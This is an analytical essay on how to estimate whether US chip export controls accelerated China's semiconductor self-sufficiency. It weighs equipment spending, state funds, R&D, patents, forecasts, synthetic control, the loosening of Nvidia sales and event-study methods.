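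China also has three candidate dates for a change of course: 2015 for Made in China 2025, 2018 for the ZTE ban, and 2023 as the first full year under the 2022 controls. Splitting a series that runs from 2008 to 2023 at those dates gives periods of seven, three, five and one years. It is impossible to estimate a slope for the last period because it has only one year of data.

### Equipment purchases

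The best public yearly series comes from the Federal Reserve's *Developments in Chinese Chipmaking, Accessible Data* (2025), which draws on a database kept by SEMI, the chip equipment industry's trade association. The series covers spending in China on machines and on building the plants (fabs) that house them.

| Year | Equipment, $ billion | Change on year before | Fab construction, $ billion |
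|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 4.5 | +30% | 0.5 |
| 2015 | 5.3 | +17% | 0.7 |
| 2016 | 6.4 | +21% | 2.2 |
| 2017 | 6.7 | +5% | 6.4 |
| 2018 | 11.4 | +70% | 7.3 |
| 2019 | 12.0 | +6% | 4.7 |
| 2020 | 16.5 | +37% | 1.8 |
| 2021 | 21.8 | +32% | 3.9 |
| 2022 | 22.4 | +3% | 8.3 |
| 2023 | 35.5 | +59% | 13.8 |

Growth in equipment spending did not pick up after 2015. It jumped in 2018, the year of the ZTE ban, but companies build a fab before they equip it, and construction spending had already nearly tripled in 2017. Many of the machines bought in 2018 were probably for fabs that firms had begun building before the ban. Construction spending then fell for two years while Washington was sanctioning Huawei and SMIC.

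A Chow test for a break in 2018, run on the logarithms of all sixteen equipment figures from 2008 to 2023, estimates growth of 17% a year before the break and 25% a year after, with a jump of 29% in 2018. F is 1.5, below the 3.9 needed at the usual 5% level. But the early years include the financial crisis, when spending halved in 2009 and then nearly trebled. If the series starts in 2010, F is 5.2 against a threshold of 4.1, so the test finds a break. If the break date can vary, with at least three years on each side, the strongest break in this shorter series is in 2013 (F = 9.6), five years before the ZTE ban and one year before the national chip fund. A single trend of 25% a year from 2013 to 2023 comes within about a fifth of every figure.

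So an honest analyst could report a break in 2018, no break, or a break in 2013, depending on the year the series starts and the statistical test used. Anyone quoting one of these results should say whether it holds if the series starts two years later.

SEMI's figures since 2022 come from a different series, which counts toolmakers' billings and should not be joined to the one above. SEMI put China's purchases at a record $49.5 billion in 2024, and SEMI (2026) put them at $49.3 billion in 2025, down 0.5%. Purchases grew very fast just after the 2022 controls but had stopped growing by 2025.

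### Purchases brought forward

Stockpiling explains part of that pattern. In January 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments were moving towards their own restrictions on chipmaking tools, and Chinese buyers stocked up before the main Dutch ones took effect later that year. Caines and colleagues point to a nearly sevenfold rise in China's imports of Dutch equipment between the announcement and the restrictions, but January 2023 was an unusually low month. Imports in October 2023 were about 3.6 times the 2022 average. Imports of Japanese equipment at the end of 2023 were only about as high as two years earlier.

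Buying ahead of this kind distorts an interrupted time series in two ways. It first produces a jump that looks like new effort, then a slump that looks like the controls working, as buyers pause to use up what they have. Gregory Allen's CSIS paper on chipmaking equipment reports that in July 2024 the heads of ASML and ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, both said Chinese customers would probably buy less soon because they were struggling to "digest" what they had bought. Many machines had not yet been installed. The flat figure for 2025 fits that forecast.

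Equipment purchases, including stockpiled Dutch machines, are also a questionable measure of self-sufficiency, because foreign firms sold China most of the equipment in these totals. From 2016 to 2024, the three largest American toolmakers increased their sales in China faster than their sales elsewhere every year. Buying foreign tools helps China make its own chips but does not directly help it make its own tools. A rise in total purchases could come from efforts to make chips, efforts to make tools, or both.

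### The chip shortage and the AI boom

Two worldwide events coincided almost exactly with the controls. The first was the chip shortage. A timeline by MERICS, a German research institute on China, dates the pandemic's disruption of car chip supplies to June 2020 and notes that Chinese chip firms adapted to serve the car industry. China's equipment spending rose 37% in 2020 and 32% in 2021. An analyst could attribute that rise to the US export-control listings of Huawei and SMIC or to the shortage.

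Monthly chip imports show the same problem in 2022. In the Federal Reserve's three-month averages, China's imports peaked at $39.9 billion in February 2022, 39% above their pre-pandemic trend. They had fallen 15% by September, before the controls existed, and fell another 16% from October to January. An interrupted time series analysis with its break set at October 2022 could easily attribute the whole fall to the controls. Caines and colleagues attribute part of it to the end of the pandemic boom in goods, and by early 2024 imports were back near the old trend, since the controls did not cover ordinary chips. Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell's CSIS article reports that China's chip output fell 9.8% in 2022 following the controls, but more than three quarters of that year had passed before the controls arrived.

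OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the October 2022 rules, and demand for AI chips soared. According to SEMI, equipment purchases in 2025 rose 90% in Taiwan and 15% worldwide. Worldwide purchases in the third quarter of 2026 almost equalled China's for all of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Global Semiconductor Equipment Billings Rise 45% to Record $48.84 Billion* (2026). China's share of the market fell from 42% in 2024 to 36% in 2025. Because the boom was worldwide, some rise in Chinese spending after 2022 would have happened under any American policy. China's flat spending in 2025 was also weak compared with spending elsewhere, perhaps because the controls kept Chinese firms from buying the advanced machines that others were ordering, or because they had already stockpiled equipment.

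### How much do Chinese toolmakers supply?

The share of Chinese equipment purchases that Chinese firms supply is closer to what people mean by self-sufficiency. For 2023, Allen estimates it at 9.6% and the investment research firm Bernstein at 15%. Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell put it at 35% for 2025, more than triple Allen's figure and a little more than double Bernstein's.

A rough check suggests that the three figures do not count the same thing. If Chinese firms supplied 35% of the $49.3 billion that SEMI recorded in 2025, they sold about $17 billion of equipment at home. Naura, the largest, had total revenue of about $3.8 billion in the first nine months of that year, so the other Chinese firms would have had to sell more than twice as much as Naura. That may be possible if Huawei's unlisted suppliers are large, but it is at least as likely that the figures use different counting rules.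 The share has very probably risen since 2022, but these figures cannot establish how fast.

The figures for self-sufficiency in chips themselves are no better. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Defiant Chip Strategy* reports that in 2022 China reached the 40% target it had set for 2020. The CSIS article puts domestic chips at about 30% of consumption in 2025. Treating the two figures as one series would suggest that the 2022 controls cut China's self-sufficiency by a quarter.

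Narrower measures avoid some of this. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that between 2019 and 2024 Chinese firms gained eight percentage points of market share in wafer-polishing machines and eight in etching machines, while lithography remained a serious constraint. China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026) counts three Chinese toolmakers among the world's twenty largest in 2025, up from one in 2022, with Naura rising from eighth to fifth. The state-owned newspaper treats 2022 as the time before American restrictions. Both comparisons show that Chinese firms gained ground under the controls, but neither gives figures from before its starting year, so they cannot show whether those gains were any faster than before.

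The domestic share also depends on Chinese rules. An analyst at the market research firm TrendForce told Electronics360's *Export controls slowed China's chip ambitions. They didn't stop them* (2026) that the authorities now require a minimum proportion of Chinese machines in a new fab before they let construction begin. Such a rule would raise the domestic share even if Chinese tools had not improved. Attributing that increase to the controls would require showing that Beijing would not have adopted the rule without them.

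### The national chip fund

State funding is the most quoted evidence that the controls spurred China, because the amounts are large and the dates seem to fit. The national chip fund raised 138.7 billion yuan in its first phase in 2014, according to Fortune (2024). The second phase began in October 2019, five months after the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, with registered capital of about 200 billion yuan ($32 billion), according to the Hoover Institution. The third phase, of 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion), dates from 24 May 2024, Fortune also reported.

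Each phase of the fund is bigger than the last, and the third is almost as big as the first two together, but steady growth would produce the same pattern, as it did in the invented series. The fund grew by about 7% a year between the first and second phases and by about 13% a year between the second and third. Growth therefore picked up after the 2022 controls, but this is a single comparison of two growth rates, both well below the growth of equipment spending over the same years. The phases also came roughly every five years, a schedule that can be explained without US policy. The fund has no figures from before 2014, so they can't be used to judge the effect of the 2015 plan.

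The composition of spending may have changed more than the total. TrendForce, citing a Chinese-language analysis, reports that the first phase invested in 23 companies and 75 projects, mostly to expand capacity, while the second shifted towards suppliers of tools and materials as American restrictions grew. Totals alone would not show this kind of redirection.

Announcement dates are a poor guide to when money is spent. The Foreign Policy Research Institute describes "an additional $40 billion in 2023" as China's response to the October 2022 controls, apparently meaning the third phase of the Big Fund. That fund did not legally exist until May 2024 and began operating only on 31 December 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *China starts Big Fund III spending*. It was still taking new stakes in the autumn of 2026, when one of its sub-funds took 15% of a new company that the chipmaker Hua Hong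 had set up in Wuxi to build a fab, according to a notice in the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻, *华虹宏力旗下无锡三期半导体公司增资约41.6亿美元 国家大基金三期旗下基金等入股* (2026). A chart that puts the whole $47.5 billion in 2023 or 2024 therefore shows a sudden jump in spending that was actually gradual.

Even the spending figures leave much out. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* cites $1.8 billion in direct subsidies to 190 listed chipmakers in 2022, on top of an unknown amount of loans and investment for unlisted ones. Provinces and cities also fund chipmakers.

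### Research spending and Allen's two readings

Allen collected research and development spending from the accounts of the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers. It has grown very fast since 2015, both before and after the United States began its controls in 2018, though growth slowed somewhat after 2021 but stayed high. Allen concludes that this is inconsistent with a simple story in which export controls caused a boom. Other researchers at CSIS disagree about the general picture. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* argues that the controls "turbocharged" Chinese efforts to stop using American tools. Both claims can be true, since a Chinese fab can replace an American machine with a Japanese one without any Chinese toolmaker doing more research.

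Allen offers two explanations for the slowdown since 2021. Either the 2022 controls took away the toolmakers' foreign help while adding little to demand for their machines, or Chinese chipmakers were hoarding foreign machines and temporarily ordered fewer local ones. If the loss of help is the cause, growth should stay slow until Chinese firms learn to make the missing parts. If hoarding is the cause, growth should recover once customers have installed their stockpiles. Later figures suggest a recovery. TrendForce has reported research spending up 96% on the year at AMEC, a maker of etching machines, and up between 30% and 50% at Naura and Hwatsing. In *半导体设备企业三季报*, a review of eight large toolmakers' results, the journalist 张 (2026) reports that AMEC had more than 18 billion yuan of orders in hand in the first half of 2026 and that orders at ACM Research's Shanghai company were up 88% on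 the year by late September.

But 张 also attributes the orders to the building of AI data centres, which would have lifted them on either reading. Naura's revenue grew 15% in the first nine months of 2026 but only 1% in the third quarter. Revenue lags orders in this industry. One toolmaker takes three to six months to deliver a machine, and customers then test it for three to 24 months before the sale counts as revenue. A policy that changed orders in October 2022 might not have affected revenue until 2023, or even 2025, so a test for a break in revenue in 2022 could miss its effect.

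The slowdown may have a more ordinary cause, though Allen does not need it to reject the boom story. Young firms rarely keep up their early growth rates, because doubling a research budget is harder when it is in the billions than when it is tiny. If growth was going to slow anyway, a straight line in logarithms sets the baseline too high, and an analyst could miss a real boost from the controls.

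Gaps in the data could hide a response to the controls. Allen's eight firms leave out Huawei, which publishes no separate figures for its chipmaking-equipment subsidiaries, and Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, China's main lithography company, which publishes none either. Huawei has the strongest reason to respond to the sanctions, since they hit it hardest. If it moved into toolmaking because of them, the largest response would be missing from the data, and the listed firms' figures would understate the total. Naura's research total, by contrast, includes work unrelated to chips, as about 18% of its revenue came from businesses such as solar and battery equipment. ChinaTalk's *China's SME Industrial Policy in 5 Charts* points out that the OECD's 2019 study of chip subsidies also had limited coverage of Chinese firms, with only two among its 21 listed companies.

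### Chinese patents and American science

The last series tracks where the scientific ideas in Chinese inventions come from. In *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation*, Chen and Esposito (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of 6.4 million Chinese invention patents for scientific phrases that had already appeared in the world's research papers, then identified which countries had produced those papers. China's share of the matched phrases rose from 1% in 2000 to 26% in 2025, while the American share fell from 32% to 17%. China overtook the US in 2021. In semiconductor patents, Chinese papers had also overtaken American ones by 2025.

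Two lines can cross without either changing course. Straight lines between those endpoints would have crossed in 2019. The actual lines crossed in 2021, so there is no sign that the sanctions brought the crossing forward, although the delay means the change was somewhat faster in the later years than in the earlier ones.

Chen and Esposito's figures for new ideas, meaning phrases that first appeared in a paper within ten years of the patent, show a clearer change of pace. China originated 7% of these phrases in 2000 and 46% in 2025, while the American share fell from 21% to 12%. China took the lead in 2017. If the American share was between 12% and 21% that year, China's was about the same, so China gained at most 14 points in the previous seventeen years and at least 25 in the following eight. Growth in China's share therefore sped up at some point in the 2010s.

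The timing of the rise still does not favour the sanctions as its cause. An idea in a 2019 patent could have first appeared in a 2010 paper, based on even older research, so any effect of the ZTE ban would appear slowly in this series. Part of the rise also comes from volume, because China now publishes more papers than any other country and a phrase that an American coined decades ago counts partly as Chinese if Chinese scientists keep using it. Among the older phrases in Chinese patents from 2025, the United States originated 41% and China only 3%. The database of papers ends in January 2024, so the latest patents lack their most recent sources. The series also does not measure access to equipment, and a Chinese chipmaker that relied entirely on Chinese science could still be unable to buy a lithography machine.

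## How can the course of events without the controls be estimated?

Analysts can estimate what a country would have done without a policy by extending its past trend, as in the spending series, but in China's case the answer depends heavily on the year the series starts. They can also look at forecasts made before the controls, study industries and countries that faced no controls, or see whether China's push weakens when Washington loosens the controls.

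### Targets and forecasts from before the controls

A forecast made by someone who did not know a policy was coming is an estimate of what would have happened without it. The gap between the forecast and the outcome equals the policy's effect plus the forecaster's other errors. The forecaster's record gives a rough idea of how large those other errors are. If their five-year forecasts usually miss by five percentage points, a miss of four points after a new policy is no evidence that the policy had an effect.

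The best-known figures from before April 2018 are the market-share targets and deadlines in the technical roadmap for Made in China 2025, which the Chinese government published in September 2015. Gregory Allen's CSIS paper on chipmaking equipment lists those for the equipment industry.

| Target | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms supply 50% of tools for 90 to 32 nanometre processes | Before 2020 | Probably missed |
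| Chinese firms supply 50% of lithography machines for 90 nanometres | Before 2020 | Missed |
| Chinese firms supply 30% of tools for 20 to 14 nanometre processes | Before 2025 | Probably missed |
| China makes an immersion lithography machine | Before 2025 | On trial in 2025 |
| China makes an EUV lithography machine | Before 2030 | Prototype in 2025 |

That the target was probably missed is inferred from total equipment sales. In 2023 Chinese firms supplied 9.6% of all equipment bought in China by Allen's estimate and 15% by Bernstein's, nearly all of it for older processes. Even if all of it had gone into 90 to 32 nanometre production, Chinese firms would have held half of that market only if it accounted for at most 19% of the country's equipment spending on Allen's figure, or 30% on Bernstein's. A share that low is possible, but 2023 was already three years past the deadline.

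Immersion machines, an older technology than EUV, print finer lines by shining deep ultraviolet light through water. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing one from a Shanghai start-up. That December, Reuters reported that a Shenzhen laboratory had a prototype EUV machine that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips.

According to Allen, a Bernstein review in September 2024 found that China would probably beat the 2015 targets for chip design and manufacturing but might miss those for equipment and materials. The 2025 figure from Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell looks much worse, with domestic chips at about 30% of consumption against a goal of 70%. China can do well by one measure and badly by the other because Bernstein judged each stage of the industry against its own targets, while the 70% goal covers chips as a whole.

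Targets make a poor baseline because governments set them to motivate people. A planner who wants banks and local officials to do their utmost will choose a higher number than a sober forecaster would. Both 2020 deadlines passed before the United States restricted chipmaking tools for China as a whole, so China's failure to meet them is better evidence about the targets than about the 2022 controls.

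Commercial forecasters have less reason to exaggerate. In May 2022, the market research firm IC Insights calculated that chips made in China had supplied 16.7% of the Chinese market in 2021, and it forecast 21.2% for 2026. Interpolating gives about 20% for 2025, but the actual figure was about 30%, according to Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell. Because the forecast predates the October 2022 rules, the ten-point gap looks like good evidence that the rules sped up China's push.

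But the two figures probably measure different things. IC Insights included chips from foreign-owned factories in China, and put the share from Chinese-owned ones at only 6.6%. If the Foreign Policy Research Institute's figure of 40% for 2022 were measured the same way, self-sufficiency would have more than doubled in a year. Published rates for neighbouring years differ by 23 points, so different counting rules could easily explain a ten-point gap between a forecast and an outcome.

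A forecast may also account for controls not yet imposed. In early 2019 IC Insights expected Chinese production to reach 20.5% of the market by 2023. In January 2021, a month after the United States put SMIC on the Entity List, it expected only 19.4% by 2025. It may have cut the forecast partly because of existing sanctions and partly because it expected more. A forecast from 2021 or 2022 can serve as a baseline for the October 2022 rules only if the forecaster expected nothing like them. Estimating the effect of all American sanctions requires a forecast from before the ZTE ban.

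Some published forecasts are deliberately cautious rather than the forecaster's best guess. In August 2026 Nvidia told investors to expect about $108 billion of revenue in the quarter ending in late October, assuming no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China. It then sold $2.4 billion of licensed ones there, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia had assumed zero because either government could stop the trade. Anyone who used that assumption as a baseline would mistake the $2.4 billion for unexpected demand.

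### Solar cells and electric cars

The United States never restricted the machines that make silicon solar cells, and China now dominates production of both the cells and the machines. These machines are similar to chipmaking machines but simpler, and Naura is a leading Chinese supplier of both.

In electric cars, the American company Tesla actively helped China's industry. It began a large push into Chinese manufacturing in late 2018 and worked closely with local suppliers such as the battery maker CATL. A Chinese state newspaper reported that by late 2024 Tesla's Shanghai factory got more than 95% of its parts locally, and more than 60 of its suppliers there had joined its global supply chain. These suppliers now also sell to Tesla's competitors. Allen cites a New York Times report that most of Tesla's early Chinese employees had moved to Chinese rivals. Elon Musk told investors that without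 trade barriers Chinese carmakers would "pretty much demolish" most other car companies.

China evidently makes serious efforts to master technologies even when no foreign government denies it access. The Tesla case also weakens the claim that selling to China keeps it dependent, since Tesla trained the suppliers and staff of its own competitors. We can't tell from the Tesla or solar case whether denial speeds up an existing effort, because nobody knows how Chinese solar firms would have fared under controls.

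The two examples are also successes, and other industries developed differently. Foreign brands outsold Chinese ones in China's passenger car market until the early 2020s, although Beijing had steered foreign carmakers into joint ventures since the 1980s in the hope of learning from them. China's C919 airliner entered service in 2023 with engines from CFM, a French-American company. In both industries China wanted independence but could buy what it needed, and it stayed dependent for decades. Jet engines resemble advanced chips more than solar cells do, since few firms can make either and most of the skill comes from long practice. For products this hard to make, Jensen Huang's view that open sales keep China buying is more plausible than the solar example suggests.

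### Lightly and heavily controlled parts of the chip industry

Comparing segments of the chip industry with each other avoids some of the differences between chips and cars. Bernstein's review allows a rough comparison. Allen concludes from it that a segment's technical and commercial complexity best predicts China's progress, and that the segments where China advanced most, or even spent most, were not the ones Washington controlled most tightly.

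One problem is what medical researchers call confounding by indication. Doctors give the strongest drugs to the sickest patients, so people on strong drugs die more often even when the drugs help. Similarly, Washington put its tightest controls on the machines that China would find hardest to replace, and China's progress on those machines would have been slow under any policy.

The lightly controlled segments are also an imperfect comparison. After October 2022, Chinese firms turned towards mature chips, which the controls mostly left alone. This spillover made those segments grow more than they would have without the controls.

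Using an unrestricted market segment to estimate what would have happened in a restricted one can be misleading. Suppose that without controls, Chinese firms would have gained 20 points of market share in an easy segment and 5 in a hard one. Washington restricts the hard segment, which spurs Chinese firms to gain 8 points there instead of 5. Some investors move to the easy segment, where Chinese firms gain 22 points. An analyst who compares 22 with 8 will conclude that the controls reduced Chinese firms' gain in the hard segment by 14 points, when they actually increased it by 3.

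The pattern Allen and Bernstein describe counts against the claim that controls are the main source of Chinese progress. But it is compatible with controls having slightly sped up or slowed progress in the hard segments.

### Could a mix of other countries stand in for China?

The economists Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal introduced a more systematic kind of comparison in 2003, to estimate what terrorism had cost the Basque Country. They called it synthetic control. Instead of picking one comparable country, the analyst builds one out of several. Call the country under the policy number 1, and the unaffected countries, known as donors, 2 to J. Each donor gets a weight w_j. No weight may be negative, and they must add up to 1. A computer chooses the weights so that the mix follows country 1 as closely as possible in the years before the policy. The estimated effect in a later year t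 is

effect_t = Y_1t − (w_2·Y_2t + … + w_J·Y_Jt)

A hypothetical country spent 6, 8 and 10 on chipmaking in the three years before a policy. Donor country A spent 10, 12 and 14, and donor country B spent 2, 4 and 6, so half of A plus half of B matches the first country's spending in every year. If A then spends 16 and B spends 10, the same mix, called the synthetic control, spends 13. If the first country spends 17, it has spent 4 more than its synthetic control.

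To judge whether a gap of 4 is large, the analyst repeats the exercise for each donor in turn, as if it had received the policy. If there are 20 donors and none has a gap that large, the country that did receive the policy ranks first out of 21, which would happen by luck about 5% of the time.

In 2017 Orkideh Gharehgozli applied the method to international sanctions on Iran and estimated that they had cut the country's output by more than 17% between 2011 and 2014. A mix that included other oil exporters could plausibly resemble Iran.

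Donors for China's chip industry are much harder to find. An average with no negative weights cannot grow faster than its fastest-growing member. According to SEMI, sales of chipmaking equipment rose nearly sevenfold in China between 2014 and 2021, but less than fourfold in South Korea, the next fastest. No such average of other places could have kept up with China even before the 2022 controls, so any gap afterwards would partly continue the old one. The analyst could allow negative weights or match growth rates rather than levels, but would then be extrapolating beyond what any other country has done.

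The donors must also be unaffected by the policy, but the main candidates were affected. Some of the advanced machines that China could no longer buy went to other countries. The United States, Japan, South Korea and the European Union also began subsidising their own chip factories, partly because of the same rivalry and fear of depending on foreign supply. Subtracting their growth from China's would remove some of the effect the analyst is trying to measure.

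Even a good match could not produce a convincing test, because SEMI divides the world outside China into only six regions. If China's gap were the largest of the seven, the probability of that happening by luck would be one in seven, or 14%. Comparisons between sanctioned and unsanctioned firms are more promising because there are far more firms than regions. A published estimate for a "synthetic China" would first need to show how closely the mix had followed China before the policy.

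### What Washington allowed and what Beijing let in

Doctors who suspect that a drug is causing a rash may stop the drug to see whether the rash clears up, a test called a dechallenge. The United States has done something similar since July 2025 by letting Chinese firms buy Nvidia's AI chips again. If the controls were driving China's effort to replace Nvidia, that effort should have weakened.

The H20 was the first chip to go back on sale. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025, the month Washington halted the sales. After Washington allowed them again in July, sales in the quarter to late October were about $50 million. In Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Colette Kress, then its finance chief, said large orders "never materialized" because of geopolitics and growing competition in China.

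Beijing contributed to this. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip that complied with the American limits. Chinese firms also objected that this chip cost too much for what it could do, according to Kwon (2026), *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감*.

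The H200 is a much better chip. According to JD Supra, a January 2026 BIS rule made it eligible for case-by-case review, along with AMD's MI325X and other chips with a total processing performance below 21,000, a measure that combines a chip's arithmetic speed with the length of the numbers it handles. Before BIS posted the rule, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had said that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*).

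Washington later approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but few chips were shipped. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that the quantity was "trivial" (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

That month Beijing began to let some chips in. Companies had to apply, stating how many H200s they wanted and why, and the total might be fewer than 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Officials wanted companies to train models on the H200 and to prefer Chinese chips for inference (running finished models). Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) said this temporarily relieved a training bottleneck but did not change the aim of self-sufficiency.

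By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026). Each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000, most of which had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). If all ten approved buyers held licences of that size, Washington had approved up to a million chips, at least five times the number Beijing was reportedly considering. For most of 2026, then, Beijing restricted the entry of H200s into the mainland more tightly than Washington did.

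AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), citing two unnamed people, reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in early November while Beijing withheld approval for large imports. That number is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion Nvidia reported for the quarter, which would come to $4,000 per chip, far below the price of its weaker export-compliant cards. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the stockpile as sales to China, or the estimate is too high. On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, said that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China, but gave no reason.

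### Chinese buyers still wanted Nvidia

Chinese companies behaved very differently from their government. By October 2026 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500, a workstation card that US rules still allow, at about $11,400 each. Orders from all Chinese customers exceeded six million, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). The card performs about as well as the RTX 6000D, which the same customers had shunned a year earlier. Kwon attributes the change to how long the controls have lasted and a worsening shortage of computing power.

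These orders exaggerate demand. Nvidia expected to make at most three million of the cards worldwide in 2027, and one source said Nvidia had told partners they might get 5% to 10% of what they asked for. Buyers who expect to receive a tenth of their order have good reason to order ten times what they need. At those rates the three companies would receive 150,000 to 300,000 cards. Prices are harder to inflate. A server with eight H200s was for sale in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan at the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier, though that figure comes from a single person who spoke to Reuters.

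Loosening the controls should also have weakened demand for Chinese chips. Cambricon, a listed Chinese designer of AI chips, had revenue of 1.77 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2025, when Washington was blocking the H20, and 1.73 billion in the third, after it had relented. Revenue barely changed, but it lags orders, and few H20s arrived to compete with Cambricon's chips. Huawei, the largest Chinese maker, does not publish its AI chip orders.

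Chinese chipmakers may also have been selling everything they could make. In that case, buyers could have turned back to Nvidia in large numbers without reducing Chinese sales. Waiting times and prices for Chinese chips would be a better measure of demand than revenue, but they are mostly private.

### Why lifting controls may not undo them

A simple equation helps in interpreting a dechallenge. Let China's push be

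push = p + q·N + r·E

Suppose the strength of China's push is p + qN + rE, where N is 1 while controls are in force and 0 otherwise, and E is 0 before the first controls and 1 from then on. The push that would exist anyway is p. The controls add q, which lasts only while they are in force, and r, which remains after they end, for example because Chinese leaders no longer trust American supply. The push therefore starts at p, rises to p + q + r under controls and falls to p + r when they are lifted. The fall equals q, so it leaves out r, the lasting part of the controls' effect.

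q is zero both if the push was independent of the controls and if the controls destroyed China's trust for good, but r is zero in the first case and large in the second. In either case, Beijing would not change course when Washington loosened the controls, so its cool reception of the H20 and H200 doesn't show which is true. But that reception counts against a large q, and so against the hope that selling more chips would lead Beijing to ease its push. Emily Harding of CSIS said in November 2026 that some American policymakers felt misled by the argument that sales would hold back China's industry, according to EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny* (2026).

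Even that conclusion is tentative, because the loosening was partial. It covered AI chips that were no longer Nvidia's best and left the 2022 restrictions on advanced chipmaking tools in place. Sales also depended on licences that Washington could refuse or withdraw. In a July 2026 survey by the US-China Business Council, which represents exporters, 66% of firms had licence applications pending beyond the legal limit of 90 days. Beijing may also have held out for better chips or used its refusal as leverage in trade talks. Nobody has tried a complete and credible withdrawal of the controls, which might have had more effect.

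To separate p from r, an analyst has to look at how Beijing behaved before the controls. Replacing imports had been official policy since at least 2015, yet until 2022 Chinese companies could generally buy Nvidia's best data-centre chips, and Beijing did not ration them. Jensen Huang has said that Nvidia had a near monopoly in that market before the restrictions. The first reports of Beijing discouraging purchases came after Washington had cut off the best chips. In September 2024, Bloomberg reported that Chinese regulators were urging companies to avoid Nvidia's H20 and buy domestic AI chips, seven months before the halt on the H20. This order of events favours lost trust as the explanation.

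But it also fits a government that starts protecting an industry once its products are good enough to use. In 2019 few Chinese companies would have accepted a local AI chip in place of Nvidia's. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, quotes an analyst who says Huawei's and Cambricon's chips could handle many inference tasks by 2026. Beijing rationed accordingly, allotting American chips to training and Chinese ones to inference. A government with no grudge against Washington might have done the same. If Chinese chips improved partly because the controls brought them customers, as Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell argue, the protection is an indirect effect of the controls even without any loss of trust.

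Better evidence of lost trust comes from Samsung and SK Hynix, South Korean memory-chip makers that have no stake in Chinese self-sufficiency but run factories in China full of American machines. In 2023 Washington let them import these machines without a licence for each shipment. It revoked that permission in 2025, then granted annual licences in December. *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026), an opinion article that cites the Japan Times, reports that by August 2026 both companies were testing tools from the Chinese firm AMEC, partly because they feared Washington would stop the supply of spare parts. They kept looking for a substitute even though they had regained access to American machines. However, neither has decided to use the Chinese tools on a large scale, and both may also want to please the Chinese authorities, who favour local machines in new factories.

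Despite their distrust, Chinese internet companies would still choose Nvidia's chips for many purposes, their 2026 orders suggest. However, companies that expect to lose their supply also have a reason to stockpile. Beijing is therefore more responsible than Chinese companies for the push continuing after the controls were loosened. Rhodium Group says Beijing is trying to forgo American chips to drive self-reliance, and expects it to continue if Washington keeps wavering between tight and loose controls.

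Since Nvidia stopped its shipments in November 2026, the experiment has been running in reverse. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst quoted by Tao, expects a long halt to speed up the switch to Chinese chips, which would mean q is above zero after all. But factory capacity, rather than demand, may limit sales of Chinese chips. SMIC's monthly capacity, most of it for older kinds of chip, grew by about 10% in the year to September 2026, so a rush of new orders might lengthen the wait for Chinese AI chips long before it raised their sales.

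## What can reactions in the days and weeks after an announcement show?

Many things besides American policy change over several years, so it is hard to attribute any one change in China's push to the controls. An event study compares an outcome just before and just after a dated announcement, when less else has had time to change. (Economists also use the term for charts that follow firms for years before and after a sanction.) Most short-window studies use share prices, because investors react within days to news about profits that may be years away.

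### From a share price to an abnormal return

The analyst starts by finding the day on which the news reached investors, which is often earlier than the day a rule takes effect. The next step is to estimate how the share normally moves with the market, using an earlier period of perhaps a hundred trading days:

R_it = α_i + β_i·R_mt + e_it

R_it is the return on share i on day t, meaning the percentage change in its price, and R_mt is the return on the whole market. β_i is the share's sensitivity to the market, α_i its average daily drift, and e_it whatever is left over. Around the announcement, the analyst subtracts the return that this equation predicts from the actual one. The difference is the abnormal return:

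AR_it = R_it − (α_i + β_i·R_mt)

If a share has a market sensitivity of 1.2 and no drift, and the market falls 2% on the day of the announcement, the share should fall 2.4%. If it rises 1% instead, its abnormal return is 1% − (−2.4%) = 3.4%.

The analyst then adds up each firm's abnormal returns over a window, say from five days before the news to five days after, averages the totals across firms and divides that average by its standard error. A ratio above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance. Analysts can easily make the standard error too small by treating shares as independent, because shares in one industry tend to rise and fall together. If the abnormal returns of 100 shares have an average correlation of only 0.05, the variance of their average is 1 + 99 × 0.05, or about 6, times what it would be if they were independent. Correcting for this reduces a ratio of 4 to about 1.6.

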